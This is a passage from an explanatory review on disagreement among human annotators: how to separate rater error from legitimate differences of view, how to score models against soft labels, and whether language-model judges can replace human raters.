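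In a survey, the true value belongs to the person who answers. A label is supposed to describe the item, but it may also reflect the rater's own view. The model allows for both. The answer that rater i gives to item j on occasion t depends on five quantities:

Yᵢⱼₜ ~ f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| μⱼ | Shared truth | The reading that people in general give a comment |
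| δᵢⱼ | Stable personal interpretation | One rater always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive, and another never does |
| βⱼ | Item difficulty | "Oh, that's just perfect" could be sincere or sarcastic, so everyone wavers |
| ρᵢ | Rater tendency | A rater considers sarcasm offensive but regularly fails to notice it |
| σᵢⱼₜ | Momentary noise | A tired rater picks the wrong answer once |

The function f turns these quantities into a probability for each answer. On the traditional view, δ is zero for everyone, so any departure from the shared truth is an error. If δ is not zero, a rater who disagrees with the majority may have reported their own view accurately.

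Item difficulty, a rater's general tendencies, a rater's stable interpretation of an item, and momentary slips produce different patterns in the data. Most raters have trouble with a difficult item, while a rater's tendency affects that person's answers to many items. A rater with a stable but unusual interpretation of an item gives the same unusual answer when shown it again, whereas a slip does not repeat. If each rater sees each item only once, the two cannot be told apart.

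### Asking raters to check their own answers

Few datasets contain more than one judgement from the same person about the same item. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is an exception, with four raters and 500 items. The task was natural language inference, in which raters assume one sentence is true and decide whether a second is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Earlier raters had disagreed about every item.

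Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four raters choose one or more labels for each item and write a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 explanations in all. In a second round at least a month later, the same raters read all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if none of the raters who gave it endorsed their own explanation.

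In one item, raters read that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and judged whether preprints can cost as much as $5. Two raters chose "neutral" because the text gives no upper limit, and they stood by that answer. Another chose "contradiction" because the text mentions cents and not $5, but later rejected their own explanation. "Contradiction" therefore counts as an error, even though two of the other raters accepted that explanation.

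Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that raters failed to endorse 221 of their own explanations, or 11%, and that 188 of the 500 items contained self-identified errors. Removing these errors raised inter-rater agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only the answers that most of the other raters accepted raised it to 0.69, though part of that increase is automatic because the rule removes answers that other raters reject. After the raters had withdrawn their own errors, the average item still had 1.5 labels, so the dataset contained human label variation as well as mistakes.

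Unpopular answers were often not mistakes. Each item also had labels from 100 crowdworkers in an earlier project. Of the 100 labels that looked most doubtful based on the crowdworkers' votes, the raters themselves later judged only 35 to be errors, compared with about 15 expected in a random 100. When the 100 were chosen using the other three raters' opinions of the explanations, 47 were errors. When they were chosen using assessments of the same explanations by GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, 46 were.

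Self-checking misses some errors and may create others. A rater who has misunderstood the task will probably accept the same faulty reasoning twice, and one who reads three opposing explanations may abandon a defensible answer because the explanations sound more confident. The raters also did not relabel the items, so the second round shows whether they still accepted a reason, not whether they would have chosen the same label.

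### Comparing items, raters and pairs of raters

Chew and colleagues tested their model with these judgements, using two definitions of error. Under the first, an answer is wrong if it differs from the consensus, meaning the label whose explanations won the most approval. Under the second, it is wrong if the rater later rejected their own explanation.

Ambiguity had opposite effects under the two definitions. On items for which raters had accepted more than one label, the odds of departing from the consensus were about nine times higher, a rise in probability from roughly 6% to 35%. But the odds that raters would reject their own answer were about a third lower. Chew and colleagues infer that raters saw their answers to ambiguous items as coherent even when other people disagreed.

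Part of this result arises because they measured ambiguity using the same second-round judgements. If the only person who supported an unusual label rejects it, the item is less likely to count as ambiguous. Independent features of the text, such as sentence length and the number of shared words, explained little under either definition.

They also propose a diagnostic for whether a task has one shared truth or several personal ones. It predicts whether one rater, the judge, will accept an explanation by another, the author:

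log-odds of acceptance = average + author effect + judge effect + item effect + pair effect

The pair effect measures whether a judge is unusually likely to accept a particular author's reasoning, given how strict the judge is and how convincing the author usually is. If the item effects vary far more than the rest, raters are struggling with the same items, which is consistent with a single shared truth. If the author and pair effects vary far more than the item effects, people are judging by different standards.

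| Source of variation | Standard deviation | Share of the variance from these four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1.08 | 49% |
| Items | 0.97 | 40% |
| Pairs | 0.48 | 10% |
| Authors | 0.13 | 1% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that personal interpretations describe this task better than a single truth does. The figures only weakly support this conclusion. Items varied much more than pairs or authors, which does not match the pattern expected for personal truths under the diagnostic. Judges varied most, but this may only mean that some were stricter than others, and judges who differ in strictness could still read every sentence the same way.

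Four raters are also very few for estimating how much raters differ. They form 16 author-judge pairs, and in four of these the raters judged their own work, which could explain some of the pair effect. The items are unusual too, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew them from a collection that left out sentences on which everyone had agreed.

Even a large pair effect would not prove that several views are valid. Two raters might agree because they learned the same mistake from the same training examples, or because both are specialists and the others are novices. Chew and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their diagnostic as evidence for human label variation, not proof of it.

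### Rating the same item twice

Chew and colleagues could not measure momentary noise directly, because the two "trials" in their analysis were two ways of scoring one answer. Sen and colleagues did measure it directly, in their study of scholars and crowdworkers, by having people rate the same item again. When one crowdworker rated a pair of specialist concepts twice, the two ratings differed about half as much as ratings by two different crowdworkers. About half of the gap between crowdworkers would therefore remain even if they had identical views. For experts in the field, under a third would remain, so inconsistency explains less of their disagreement.

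Having raters label the same items twice gives an estimate of their random error. This estimate is also useful when scoring a model, since no model can predict a rater's slips. But raters may remember their first answers, which would make them look more consistent than they are, so the two sessions should be some weeks apart.

### More raters and more context

If disagreement is random error around one answer, many ratings should cluster around that answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this on 496 pairs of sentences, averaging 39 usable ratings per pair. Raters used a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. The researchers removed 14 people whose ratings were far out of line with everyone else's, which may have excluded some sincere minority views. They also rescaled the remaining ratings,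 because some people use the ends of a slider more than others.

For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, the pattern that random error around one answer would produce. The other could combine several curves. In about 20% of the pairs, the second model found a second cluster that held more than a fifth of the weight. For example, raters divided over whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully. Where the second model used extra clusters, it generally predicted the ten ratings set aside better than the single curve did, so the clusters were not just quirks of the sample.

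The ratings for most pairs formed a single cluster, so an average would describe them reasonably well. For the rest, an average could fall between two clusters, at a value few people chose. Yes-or-no answers cannot show whether raters form one cluster or two. If a third of raters call a comment toxic, all the raters may be unsure, or they may be split into two confident groups.

Raters might also disagree because they imagine different missing details. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this by showing people either two words, two sentences that contained them, or a full paragraph followed by a sentence. The variance of the ratings rose with each increase in context, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. When raters saw only the words, they mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, some decided that it ruled picnicking out,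 while others remained neutral.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this test exploratory because longer passages take more effort and tired raters make more random errors. But random errors should not create separate clusters, and the paper's measure of clustering also rose, from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, then stayed almost the same for paragraphs.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, found that context can help if raters are unsure. They asked each rater for a range of acceptable ratings instead of one number. They measured ambiguity by the average width of the ranges, and disagreement by comparing the overlap between different people's ranges with the overlap expected by chance for ranges of the same width. Wide ranges suggest that individuals are uncertain, while narrow ranges in different places suggest that confident people disagree.

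The researchers tested this by having raters judge the toxicity of 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and the relatedness of 50 pairs of words. Showing raters the message that each comment replied to reduced the ambiguity score by 25.7% for the five most ambiguous comments. Across all 50 comments, the extra context raised the disagreement score by 3.5%, though this change was not significant by the researchers' standard. Knowing what a comment replied to may make people surer of their own judgments without making them agree more with each other.

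### Letting raters discuss

Discussion can correct an error if one person noticed something the others missed. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) recruited 316 online raters for two tasks. In one, raters judged whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic. In the other, they used a written definition to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place.

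The researchers put raters in groups of three, each with one person who disagreed with the other two. After two rounds of text chat, each rater privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". A disagreement counted as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label. The analysis covered 308 groups, including 102 that had lost a member and were split one against one.

Schaekermann and colleagues report that groups split two against one adopted the majority's label about half the time. Other outcomes included adopting the dissenter's label and staying divided, which suggests that dissenters did not simply give in. The paper does not report the overall share of disagreements that groups resolved.

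Discussion made raters more accurate in the task about places, where 25 of the sentences had a known answer. Raters who reconsidered their answers alone, or after seeing how their group had voted, did not improve significantly. The arguments therefore seem to have mattered more than reconsidering or pressure to agree with the majority.

The study had no such check for sarcasm, and raters were no less likely to resolve disagreements about sarcasm than disagreements about places. Groups can evidently agree on a label for a subjective item, so agreement after discussion is weak evidence that the item had a correct answer. Raters also had a small financial reason to agree, because the study offered 50 cents each time a whole group chose the expert answer.

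Groups were less likely to agree when members attributed their disagreement to a fuzzy definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. But members gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to settle it.

To improve the instructions, Chen and Zhang had small groups discuss items and propose general rules, for instance that statements about policies rather than people are not toxic. New raters then saw these rules while labelling the items. On the five items with the most disagreement in each task, the disagreement score fell by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for toxicity. These percentages measure the change in the score, not the share of disputes resolved.

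Items with extreme scores also tend to get less extreme scores the next time, even if nothing has changed. Chen and Zhang did not repeat the original condition to measure this effect. But raters who saw extra context instead of the new rules showed no significant fall in disagreement on the same items, which is some evidence that the rules helped. Across all 50 items in each task, the rules had no significant effect.

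When a new rule reduces disagreement, the original question was probably vague. The earlier raters did not necessarily make mistakes, since they may have answered it sensibly in different ways. The yes-or-no criteria that Rair and colleagues tested can expose vague questions before a team settles on gold labels. The team examines each criterion only on items where at least one person said yes. Otherwise, a criterion about something rare would look reliable because everyone usually answers no. Frequent split votes may indicate vague wording, although Rair and colleagues accept that the splits may also reflect legitimate differences.

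### Testing comments B and C

The nine raters' existing answers provide some evidence about comment B. If its three "toxic" answers had been distributed among the raters at random, all three would have come from group Y in only one of 84 possible arrangements (1.2%). Comment C's pattern, two "toxic" answers from group X and one from group Y, would occur in 45 of the 84 (54%).

A developer should not rely on this calculation alone, because among 1,000 comments with three "toxic" answers each, chance would produce about 12 with the same pattern as comment B. If the developer picked out comment B because of its pattern, the next step is to show it to new members of both groups, or to check whether the same raters split the same way on similar comments.

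The answers to comment C may reflect a real difference even though they are evenly spread. The three people who called it toxic may share a dislike of swearing unrelated to their group. To find out, the developer could ask all nine raters to label both comments again a month later.

Suppose that answers to comment C are pure noise, and each rater has a one-in-three chance of saying "toxic" on each occasion. The probability that a rater gives the same answer twice is then:

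(1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9

If the raters answered at random, about five of the nine should repeat their answers when asked again. The comment might well receive three "toxic" answers again, but mostly from different people. Its soft label would then stay the same, and the noise would be visible only in the disaggregated labels. If all nine raters repeated their answers, noise would be a poor explanation, because random answers would produce that result only 0.5% of the time.

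If the answers to comment C change, the raters may have been careless or the comment may be ambiguous. Asking raters for ranges would help separate these causes. Raters who find the comment ambiguous will probably give wide ranges and accept explanations for both labels, while careless raters are more likely to reject their own earlier explanations. If the answers converge once raters see the surrounding conversation, missing context was probably the problem.

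If all nine raters give the same answers when they rate comment B again, their disagreement is unlikely to come from momentary slips, but one group could still share a mistake. The developer could ask the raters for their reasons and show each group the other's. If members of group X learn that a word in the comment is a slur and change their answers, their first answers were errors by their own standard. If they already knew this and still consider the word's friendly use harmless, the groups have different standards, and collecting more answers will not remove the difference. Because the three raters on one side may feel pressure to agree with the six on the other, all nine should give their final answers privately and be free to remain divided.

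If raters still disagree after all these checks, their disagreement is stable and informed. Even so, one side may not be reasonable, because a rater can hold an indefensible view consistently and argue for it in every discussion.

| Test | Data it needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Compare groups | Answers linked to raters and their groups, preferably for new comments or new raters | Whether a split follows group lines more closely than chance would produce |
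| Repeat the rating | Labels from the same raters for the same items, some weeks apart | How much disagreement is momentary noise |
| Check one's own reasons | An explanation for each label, which its author judges again later | Which answers raters no longer defend |
| Compare sources of variance | Many raters who judge the same items and each other's explanations | Whether disagreement varies mainly with items, judges or pairs of raters |
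| Look for clusters | Dozens of ratings per item on a scale | Whether opinions gather around one answer or several |
| Ask for ranges | The lowest and highest rating that each person would accept | Whether individuals are unsure or confident people disagree |
| Add context | Ratings with and without the surrounding conversation | Whether missing information made raters unsure |
| Split up the definition | Several raters' yes-or-no answers to each part | Which parts may be vague and which overlap |
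| Hold a discussion | Private answers before and after, with an option to stay divided | Whether new facts or arguments change people's answers |

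## How to score a model when there is no single right answer

Careful raters may label comment B differently even in a dataset without errors, so a developer testing a model on that comment has to decide what to compare its prediction with. Most developers use the majority label, which can make a model look much better than many of the raters would judge it to be.

### What accuracy against the majority hides

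Suppose a model flags comment A as toxic and passes comments B and C. It matches all three gold labels, so its accuracy is 100%. But it matches only 21 of the 27 answers the nine raters gave. The table compares this model with one that flags comments A and B.

| Model | Accuracy on gold labels | Agreement with all 27 answers | Agreement with group X | Agreement with group Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
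| Flags A | 100% | 78% | 89% | 56% |
| Flags A and B | 67% | 67% | 56% | 89% |

A model that gives one answer per comment can agree with at most 21 of the 27 answers, because it can do no better than match the majority on every comment. The first model's lead also depends on the make-up of the panel. If the two groups counted equally, both models would score 72%.

*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) describes two alternatives. A developer can compare the model's probabilities with the spread of raters' answers, or test predictions against each rater's answers separately and average the results. The paper rejects the proposal to test models only on items that raters agree about, because this raises scores by leaving out the difficult part of the task. In the running example, such a test would contain only comment A, and both models would score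 100%.

### The disagreement deconvolution

Scoring a model against every individual answer penalises it when a rater clicks the wrong button. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) propose scoring models against each rater's primary label instead, the label that person would give most often if they judged the same item many times, attentively and without remembering their earlier answers.

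Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the flip rate, which is how often a rater's answer differs from their primary label.
2. Use the flip rate to estimate what share of raters has each primary label.
3. Draw at least ten labels for each item in those proportions, to make a new test set.
4. Score the model on the new test set with any ordinary measure, such as accuracy.

The first step uses items that the same person labelled twice. On a yes-or-no question, the two answers differ only if exactly one of them is a flip. If f is the flip rate and r is the share of repeated ratings that differ, then:

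r = 2f(1 − f), so f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

If p is the share of raters who said "toxic", the estimated share whose primary label is "toxic" is:

p* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

Gordon and colleagues set any negative result to zero. They demonstrate the method on 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, most of them rated by four to ten people. The dataset contained 100,696 repeated ratings, but very few for any one comment, so they pooled comments on which raters had split in similar proportions. Among comments that 55% to 60% of raters had called toxic, 29.1% of repeated ratings differed, which gives a flip rate of 17.6%. For a comment with six "toxic" answers out of ten, the corrected share, p*, is 0.424 / 0.648, or about 65%. The correction moves the shares towards the majority answer because flips make opinion look more evenly divided than it is.

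Many datasets have no repeated ratings. For these, Gordon and colleagues predict each person's answers from those of people who answered similarly, using the kind of algorithm that recommends films. They treat the algorithm's error rate as the flip rate.

They then tested an "oracle", an imaginary model that always predicts the majority label. It scores perfectly on gold labels in every task.

| Task | Data | Measure | Oracle's score on raw individual answers | Oracle's score after the correction |
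|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 1.8 million comments | ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of articles | 50 articles, 26 raters each | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Over 100,000 pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Meaning of a word in a sentence | 177 sentences, 10 raters each | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Object in a photograph | 10,000 photographs, 50 raters each | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |

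The majority label works well for word meanings and fairly well for photographs, but poorly for toxicity and credibility. On toxicity, the oracle, which always predicts the majority label, has a recall of only 0.494. It misses about half of the "toxic" primary labels because they belong to comments that the majority did not call toxic.

The paper's headline fall in ROC AUC (called AUC in earlier sections) on the toxicity task, from 0.95 to 0.73, compares two different models. The first figure is the best published score of a real model on gold labels, and the second is the oracle's corrected score. Gordon and colleagues also scored one real model, from a public competition, both ways, and its score fell from 0.973 to 0.726. The lower score is 99% of the oracle's, so imitating the majority better would hardly improve it.

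Gordon and colleagues describe the oracle's scores as the highest that any classifier could reach. This is true of accuracy but not of ROC AUC, which depends on how a model ranks comments. The oracle outputs only yes or no, so a model that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic could score higher on ROC AUC.

The corrected scores also depend on how the developer estimates the flip rate. With the film-recommendation method, the oracle's score on toxicity was 0.806 instead of 0.734. The results for credibility, word meanings and photographs use that method, so they may be too favourable.

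To check the correction, Gordon and colleagues used 2,662 cases in which one person had rated the same comment at least three times. They treated the person's most common answer as the primary label. The correction closed 27.4% of the gap between the uncorrected accuracy and the accuracy based on these labels, and 35.5% of the gap for ROC AUC.

Pooling comments with similar splits can also distort a minority's view. Suppose the flip rate for comments that split six to three is also 17.6%. The correction would then reduce the share of "toxic" labels from 33% to 24% for both comments B and C. This might be reasonable for comment C if some of its answers were slips, but if all three members of group Y would call comment B toxic every time, the correction removes part of a stable opinion. Repeated ratings of comment B itself would avoid this, but few datasets have them.

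### Comparing whole distributions

The deconvolution suits a system that must make a single decision, such as whether to remove a comment. If a model instead predicts how divided people will be, the developer can compare its probabilities with the soft label. In the formulas below, pₖ is the share of raters who chose answer k, and qₖ is the model's probability for that answer.

**Cross-entropy:** −Σ pₖ ln qₖ (the loss used earlier to train on soft labels, written for any number of answers)

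**Jensen-Shannon divergence:** ½ Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ ln(qₖ / mₖ), where mₖ is the average of pₖ and qₖ

**Manhattan distance:** Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

**Wasserstein distance:** Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|, where Pₖ and Qₖ are the shares for answer k and every answer below it on an ordered scale with equal steps

Lower values are better on all four. If a model gives comment B a 5% probability of being toxic, the Manhattan distance from the comment's soft label is |1/3 − 0.05| + |2/3 − 0.95|, or about 0.57.

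| Predicted probability that comment B is toxic | Against the gold label | Manhattan distance | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Right | 0.57 | 0.07 | 1.03 |
| 33% | Right | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 60% | Wrong | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.78 |

All three measures score a prediction of 60% better than one of 5%, even though only the 5% prediction matches the gold label. Manhattan distance gives the two predictions almost the same score because it counts each percentage point of error equally, while the other two measures penalise near-certainty more heavily when raters disagree.

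Cross-entropy is infinite if a model gives zero probability to an answer that any rater chose. Even a perfect prediction scores above zero when raters disagree, so a developer cannot use cross-entropy to compare performance on datasets with different levels of disagreement. Jensen-Shannon divergence is always 0 for a perfect match and never exceeds 0.69.

Wasserstein distance is useful when the answers have an order. In one sarcasm dataset, four raters judged how sarcastic a person was being when they replied "hi" to a friend's "hi!". On a scale from 1 (not sarcastic) to 6 (completely sarcastic), they answered 1, 1, 2 and 3. A model that was certain of 4 and a model that was certain of 6 would both have a Manhattan distance of 2, because no rater gave either answer. Their Wasserstein distances would be 2.25 and 4.25, because 4 is closer to the raters' answers than 6 is.

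All of these scores depend on how many raters the dataset has. Even a model that predicted the exact share of a population that would call a comment toxic would rarely match the soft label from nine people. With very few raters, Manhattan distance can favour the wrong prediction, a fault that cross-entropy does not have. Suppose 20% of people would call a comment toxic, and three random raters judge it. In just over half of such panels, nobody will say "toxic". A model that predicts 0% will therefore have a slightly lower average Manhattan distance (0.400) than one that correctly predicts 20% (0.410).

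The choice of raters matters at least as much. If the panel had three people from group X and six from group Y, comment B's soft label would be two-thirds "toxic". A prediction of 33% would then have a Manhattan distance of 0.67 from the label instead of 0.

### Why ordinary calibration fails

Developers often want to know whether they can trust a model's confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it is 80% sure of each of 100 answers, for example, about 80 of them should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into groups with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

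ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in group m, and N is the total number of predictions.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, point out that calibration error penalises an accurate account of human disagreement. Suppose a model's confidence exactly matches the share of the nine raters who chose each label. It is 100% sure that comment A is toxic, and 67% sure that comments B and C are not. All three answers match the gold labels, so its accuracy is 100% at both levels of confidence. Its calibration error is (1/3 × 0) + (2/3 × 0.33), or 0.22. A model that was completely certain of every majority label would score a perfect 0.

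The same thing happened on real data. Baan and colleagues used about 1,500 sentence pairs from the ChaosNLI dataset, in which 100 raters had judged whether one sentence follows from another. Predictions that exactly matched the share of raters choosing each label had a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model that matched the majority on only 74% of the pairs, had a lower, and therefore better, error of 0.14.

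Temperature scaling, a common adjustment that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme using a single setting, reduced RoBERTa's error on the usual measure to 0.03. A developer who looked only at that measure would have thought the problem almost solved. But the model's average distance from the raters' shares (half the Manhattan distance) fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. After the adjustment, fewer predictions were badly wrong, but fewer matched the raters closely.

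Baan and colleagues propose three replacements, which are most informative together:

- **Entropy** compares how undecided the model is with how divided the raters were. A model that called comment B two-thirds "toxic" would pass, although it had the shares the wrong way round.
- **Ranking** checks whether the model puts the answers in the same order of popularity. Any prediction below 50% "toxic" would pass for comment B.
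- **Distance** compares the full set of probabilities with the raters' shares, and only an exact match scores 0.

To find out what a good distance would be, they drew 20 of the 100 answers for each pair and used them to predict the full set. Both versions of RoBERTa made far more large errors than these samples. The comparison slightly favours the samples, because their 20 answers were also among the 100, but it gives developers a more realistic target than zero.

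### The Learning With Disagreements competitions

Since 2021, researchers have compared methods through a series of competitions called Learning With Disagreements. The organisers release datasets that keep each annotator's labels separate, and teams predict answers for items whose labels they have not seen.

The first competition used existing language and image datasets and scored models on both gold labels and cross-entropy. Basile and colleagues report that models accounting for noise and disagreement had the best cross-entropy in nearly all cases. Humour was the only subjective task. More than 100 groups downloaded the data, but few took part.

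In 2023 the organisers chose four datasets on offensive or abusive language, and made cross-entropy the main score. Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, describe them:

- 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration, which three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three other people judged for hate speech
- 943 Arabic tweets, which a conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman judged for sexism
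- 4,050 conversations with chatbots, which experts in gender studies judged for abuse
- 10,753 tweets on three American political and health topics, which more than 800 online raters judged for offensiveness.

The Brexit dataset contains real examples of the pattern in comment B. Whenever the two groups completely disagreed about a tweet, the Muslim immigrants called it hateful and the other three raters did not.

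Thirty teams submitted predictions. The best cross-entropy scores ranged from 0.185 on the chatbot conversations to 0.472 on the political tweets, largely because raters disagreed more about the tweets. The organisers also checked how well the 14 best systems predicted gold labels. On items where 40% to 60% of raters chose each label, the systems were wrong 46% of the time, little better than tossing a coin. A gold label that depends on one or two votes is hard to predict, so a wrong prediction is weak evidence about a model's quality.

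The top two teams trained on soft labels, but so did some of the worst. The seven best teams did not publish papers about their systems, so the reasons for their success are unclear.

For the third competition, the organisers replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan distance for categories and Wasserstein distance for ordered scales. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found some of cross-entropy's properties counterintuitive. The organisers also set two tasks. In the soft-label task, systems predicted the share of raters who gave each answer. In the perspectivist task, systems predicted each rater's label for a new item from that rater's earlier answers and, optionally, some demographic information (*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025).

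The table compares the best score on each dataset with a baseline that always predicts the most common set of shares or label in the training data. Lower scores are better, and scores are comparable only within the same dataset and task.

| Dataset | Items | Soft labels: best | Soft labels: baseline | Individual raters: best | Individual raters: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm in conversation, from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
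| Irony in nine languages, yes or no | 18,778 | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Whether two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5 | 500 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 500 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

On irony, the best system predicted about 71% of individual answers correctly, a small improvement on the baseline's 68%, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline. The organisers suggest that having 506 raters made the task harder. In the two smallest datasets, the same four people labelled everything and explained their answers. The three leading teams all used these explanations, so their results may not carry over to datasets without them.

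Opt-ICL was the overall winner of both tasks. Its developers trained a language model on more than 40 other datasets with a lot of disagreement, then on each competition dataset. In the prompt, they included as many of a rater's earlier answers as would fit. These examples greatly improved the model's predictions, while demographic information made almost no difference, much as Orlikowski and colleagues had found with other datasets.

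The top three teams all produced soft labels by predicting each rater's answer and then combining the predictions. The second-placed team, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), conclude in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that this method gives competitive results, but they also see promise in predicting soft labels directly. Model size was not decisive, since the third-placed team used BERT, a much smaller model, and had the best scores on both small datasets.

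Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test how well systems would predict a new user's ratings. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect such predictions to be critical in practice.

### What these scores leave out

A model could match every soft label in a test without identifying why people disagreed. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, set out seven requirements for models that deal with subjective questions. A model should:

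1. recognise when a question is subjective
2. recognise which kind of subjectivity is involved
3. recognise what causes it
4. predict people's judgements accurately
5. give each opinion a probability that matches how common it is
6. represent all perspectives, including those of minorities
7. express them to users in a helpful way.

The second requirement depends on a distinction between ambiguity and what Khurana and colleagues call polyphony. An ambiguous text lacks information that readers need to interpret it, whereas people can understand a polyphonic text and still reasonably judge it differently. For example, the meaning of "I hate boomers" is clear, but people disagree about whether an age group can be a target of hate speech. If comment C is ambiguous and comment B is polyphonic, a moderator might look for more context for C, but context would not settle the disagreement over B.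 None of the distributional measures shows whether a model can distinguish ambiguity from polyphony.

Khurana and colleagues examined 64 papers and found that most concentrated on the fourth requirement. None explicitly tested whether a model could recognise the kind of subjectivity, none tested how it expressed different views to users, and only one directly tested whether it could identify the cause. The survey was not exhaustive and one person classified each paper, so the exact counts matter less than the gaps. The requirements can also conflict, because a reply that lists every perspective may overwhelm the user.

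Developers can also report separate scores for questions on which raters agree and those on which they disagree. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, did this for models that process both video and text. They used 300 posts about a German state election, all of which TikTok had removed. Raters agreed fairly well on whether a post was political or about the election, but less well on whether it was intolerant or entertaining. They scored models on the first two questions against the majority label, and on the other two against the share of raters who chose each label.

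The study compared three sizes of model from each of two families, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 VL. Larger models generally did well where raters agreed, but on intolerance the medium-sized model in each family came closest to matching how the raters split. One measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted and actual share, so lower is better. The medium Gemma model scored 0.17 and the largest 0.31, while the medium Qwen model scored 0.12 and the largest 0.20.

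Ruiz and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may make them too confident, but did not test this. The pattern was also inconsistent, since the largest Qwen model did best on both questions about entertainment. The study covers five questions and two families of older models, so it is weak evidence about the effect of size. But it does show that a ranking based on majority labels may not hold for contested questions.

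### Whether the scores reward prejudice and noise

Critics can object that a distributional score rewards a model for copying raters' mistakes and prejudices. If two of nine raters call a threat against a minority harmless out of prejudice, the prediction that scores best on every measure above gives "not toxic" a probability of 22%. A model that is certain the threat is toxic gets an infinite cross-entropy.

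Developers can reasonably answer the part of this objection about noise, because they can check for rater error before scoring or apply a correction such as the deconvolution. Neither method removes all the noise, but majority labels are noisy too, particularly when the vote is close.

These methods do not remove prejudice, because prejudiced raters may give the same answer every time. Defenders of distributional scores can reply, as perspectivists do, that recording or predicting an opinion does not endorse it. A platform may need to know that 22% of people would see no harm in a threat, and it can still remove the threat. Majority labels do not protect against prejudice either. If five of the nine raters shared the prejudice, the gold label would be "not toxic" and the other four answers would be lost.

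This reply works only if the developer keeps the prediction separate from the decision. A chatbot that chose its answers in proportion to the raters' shares would call the threat harmless about one time in five, and it would get a good distributional score for doing so. Gordon and colleagues warn that their own method gives every rater one vote, so the easiest way to improve a score is to satisfy the largest group. They suggest asking the people affected how much weight each rater's view should have.

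A developer who thinks the two raters' answers are indefensible can instead score the model against a written policy that forbids threats. The developer can separately report how well the model predicts the share of raters who gave each answer.

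## Whether language models can replace human raters

Collecting answers from people is slow and costly, so many developers now get labels from language models. They do this in two ways.

In the first, one model's answer replaces the gold label. A developer who wants to know how often a chatbot writes toxic replies can send each reply to a second model, called a judge, and count how often it answers "toxic". In the second, the developer asks a model how a group of people would split, such as what share of readers would call comment B toxic. A judge that always matched the majority would be perfect for the first use, but its answers wouldn't show how many people disagreed.

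### Rating indeterminacy

Developers usually check a language model judge by collecting several human ratings for each item, combining them into a gold label, and counting how often the judge matches it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this check can lead developers to pick the wrong judge when a single rater considers more than one answer to an item reasonable, a condition the paper calls rating indeterminacy.

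*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, an earlier workshop paper, attributes task indeterminacy to ambiguous items and to vague instructions that rely on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype".

Most rating tasks allow only one answer. A rater who thinks both "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable still has to choose, and may choose "not toxic" because they are generally reluctant to accuse people. A judge that would also accept both answers may choose "toxic". The comparison then counts a disagreement, although the rater and the judge accept the same answers. It can also count an agreement when the judge matches the rater's choice but would have rejected the other answer, which the rater considered reasonable.

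Guerdan and colleagues propose asking for a response set, which is every answer the rater considers reasonable. They summarise the effect of forcing a choice with a number, β, the probability that someone who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. If p is the share of raters who chose "toxic", and everyone who chose it also considers it reasonable, then:

share who accept "toxic" = p + β(1 − p)

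For comment C, p is one-third. The share who accept "toxic" is 33% if β is 0, 67% if β is 0.5, and 100% if β is 1. The nine forced answers are the same in all three cases, so nobody can work out β from them.

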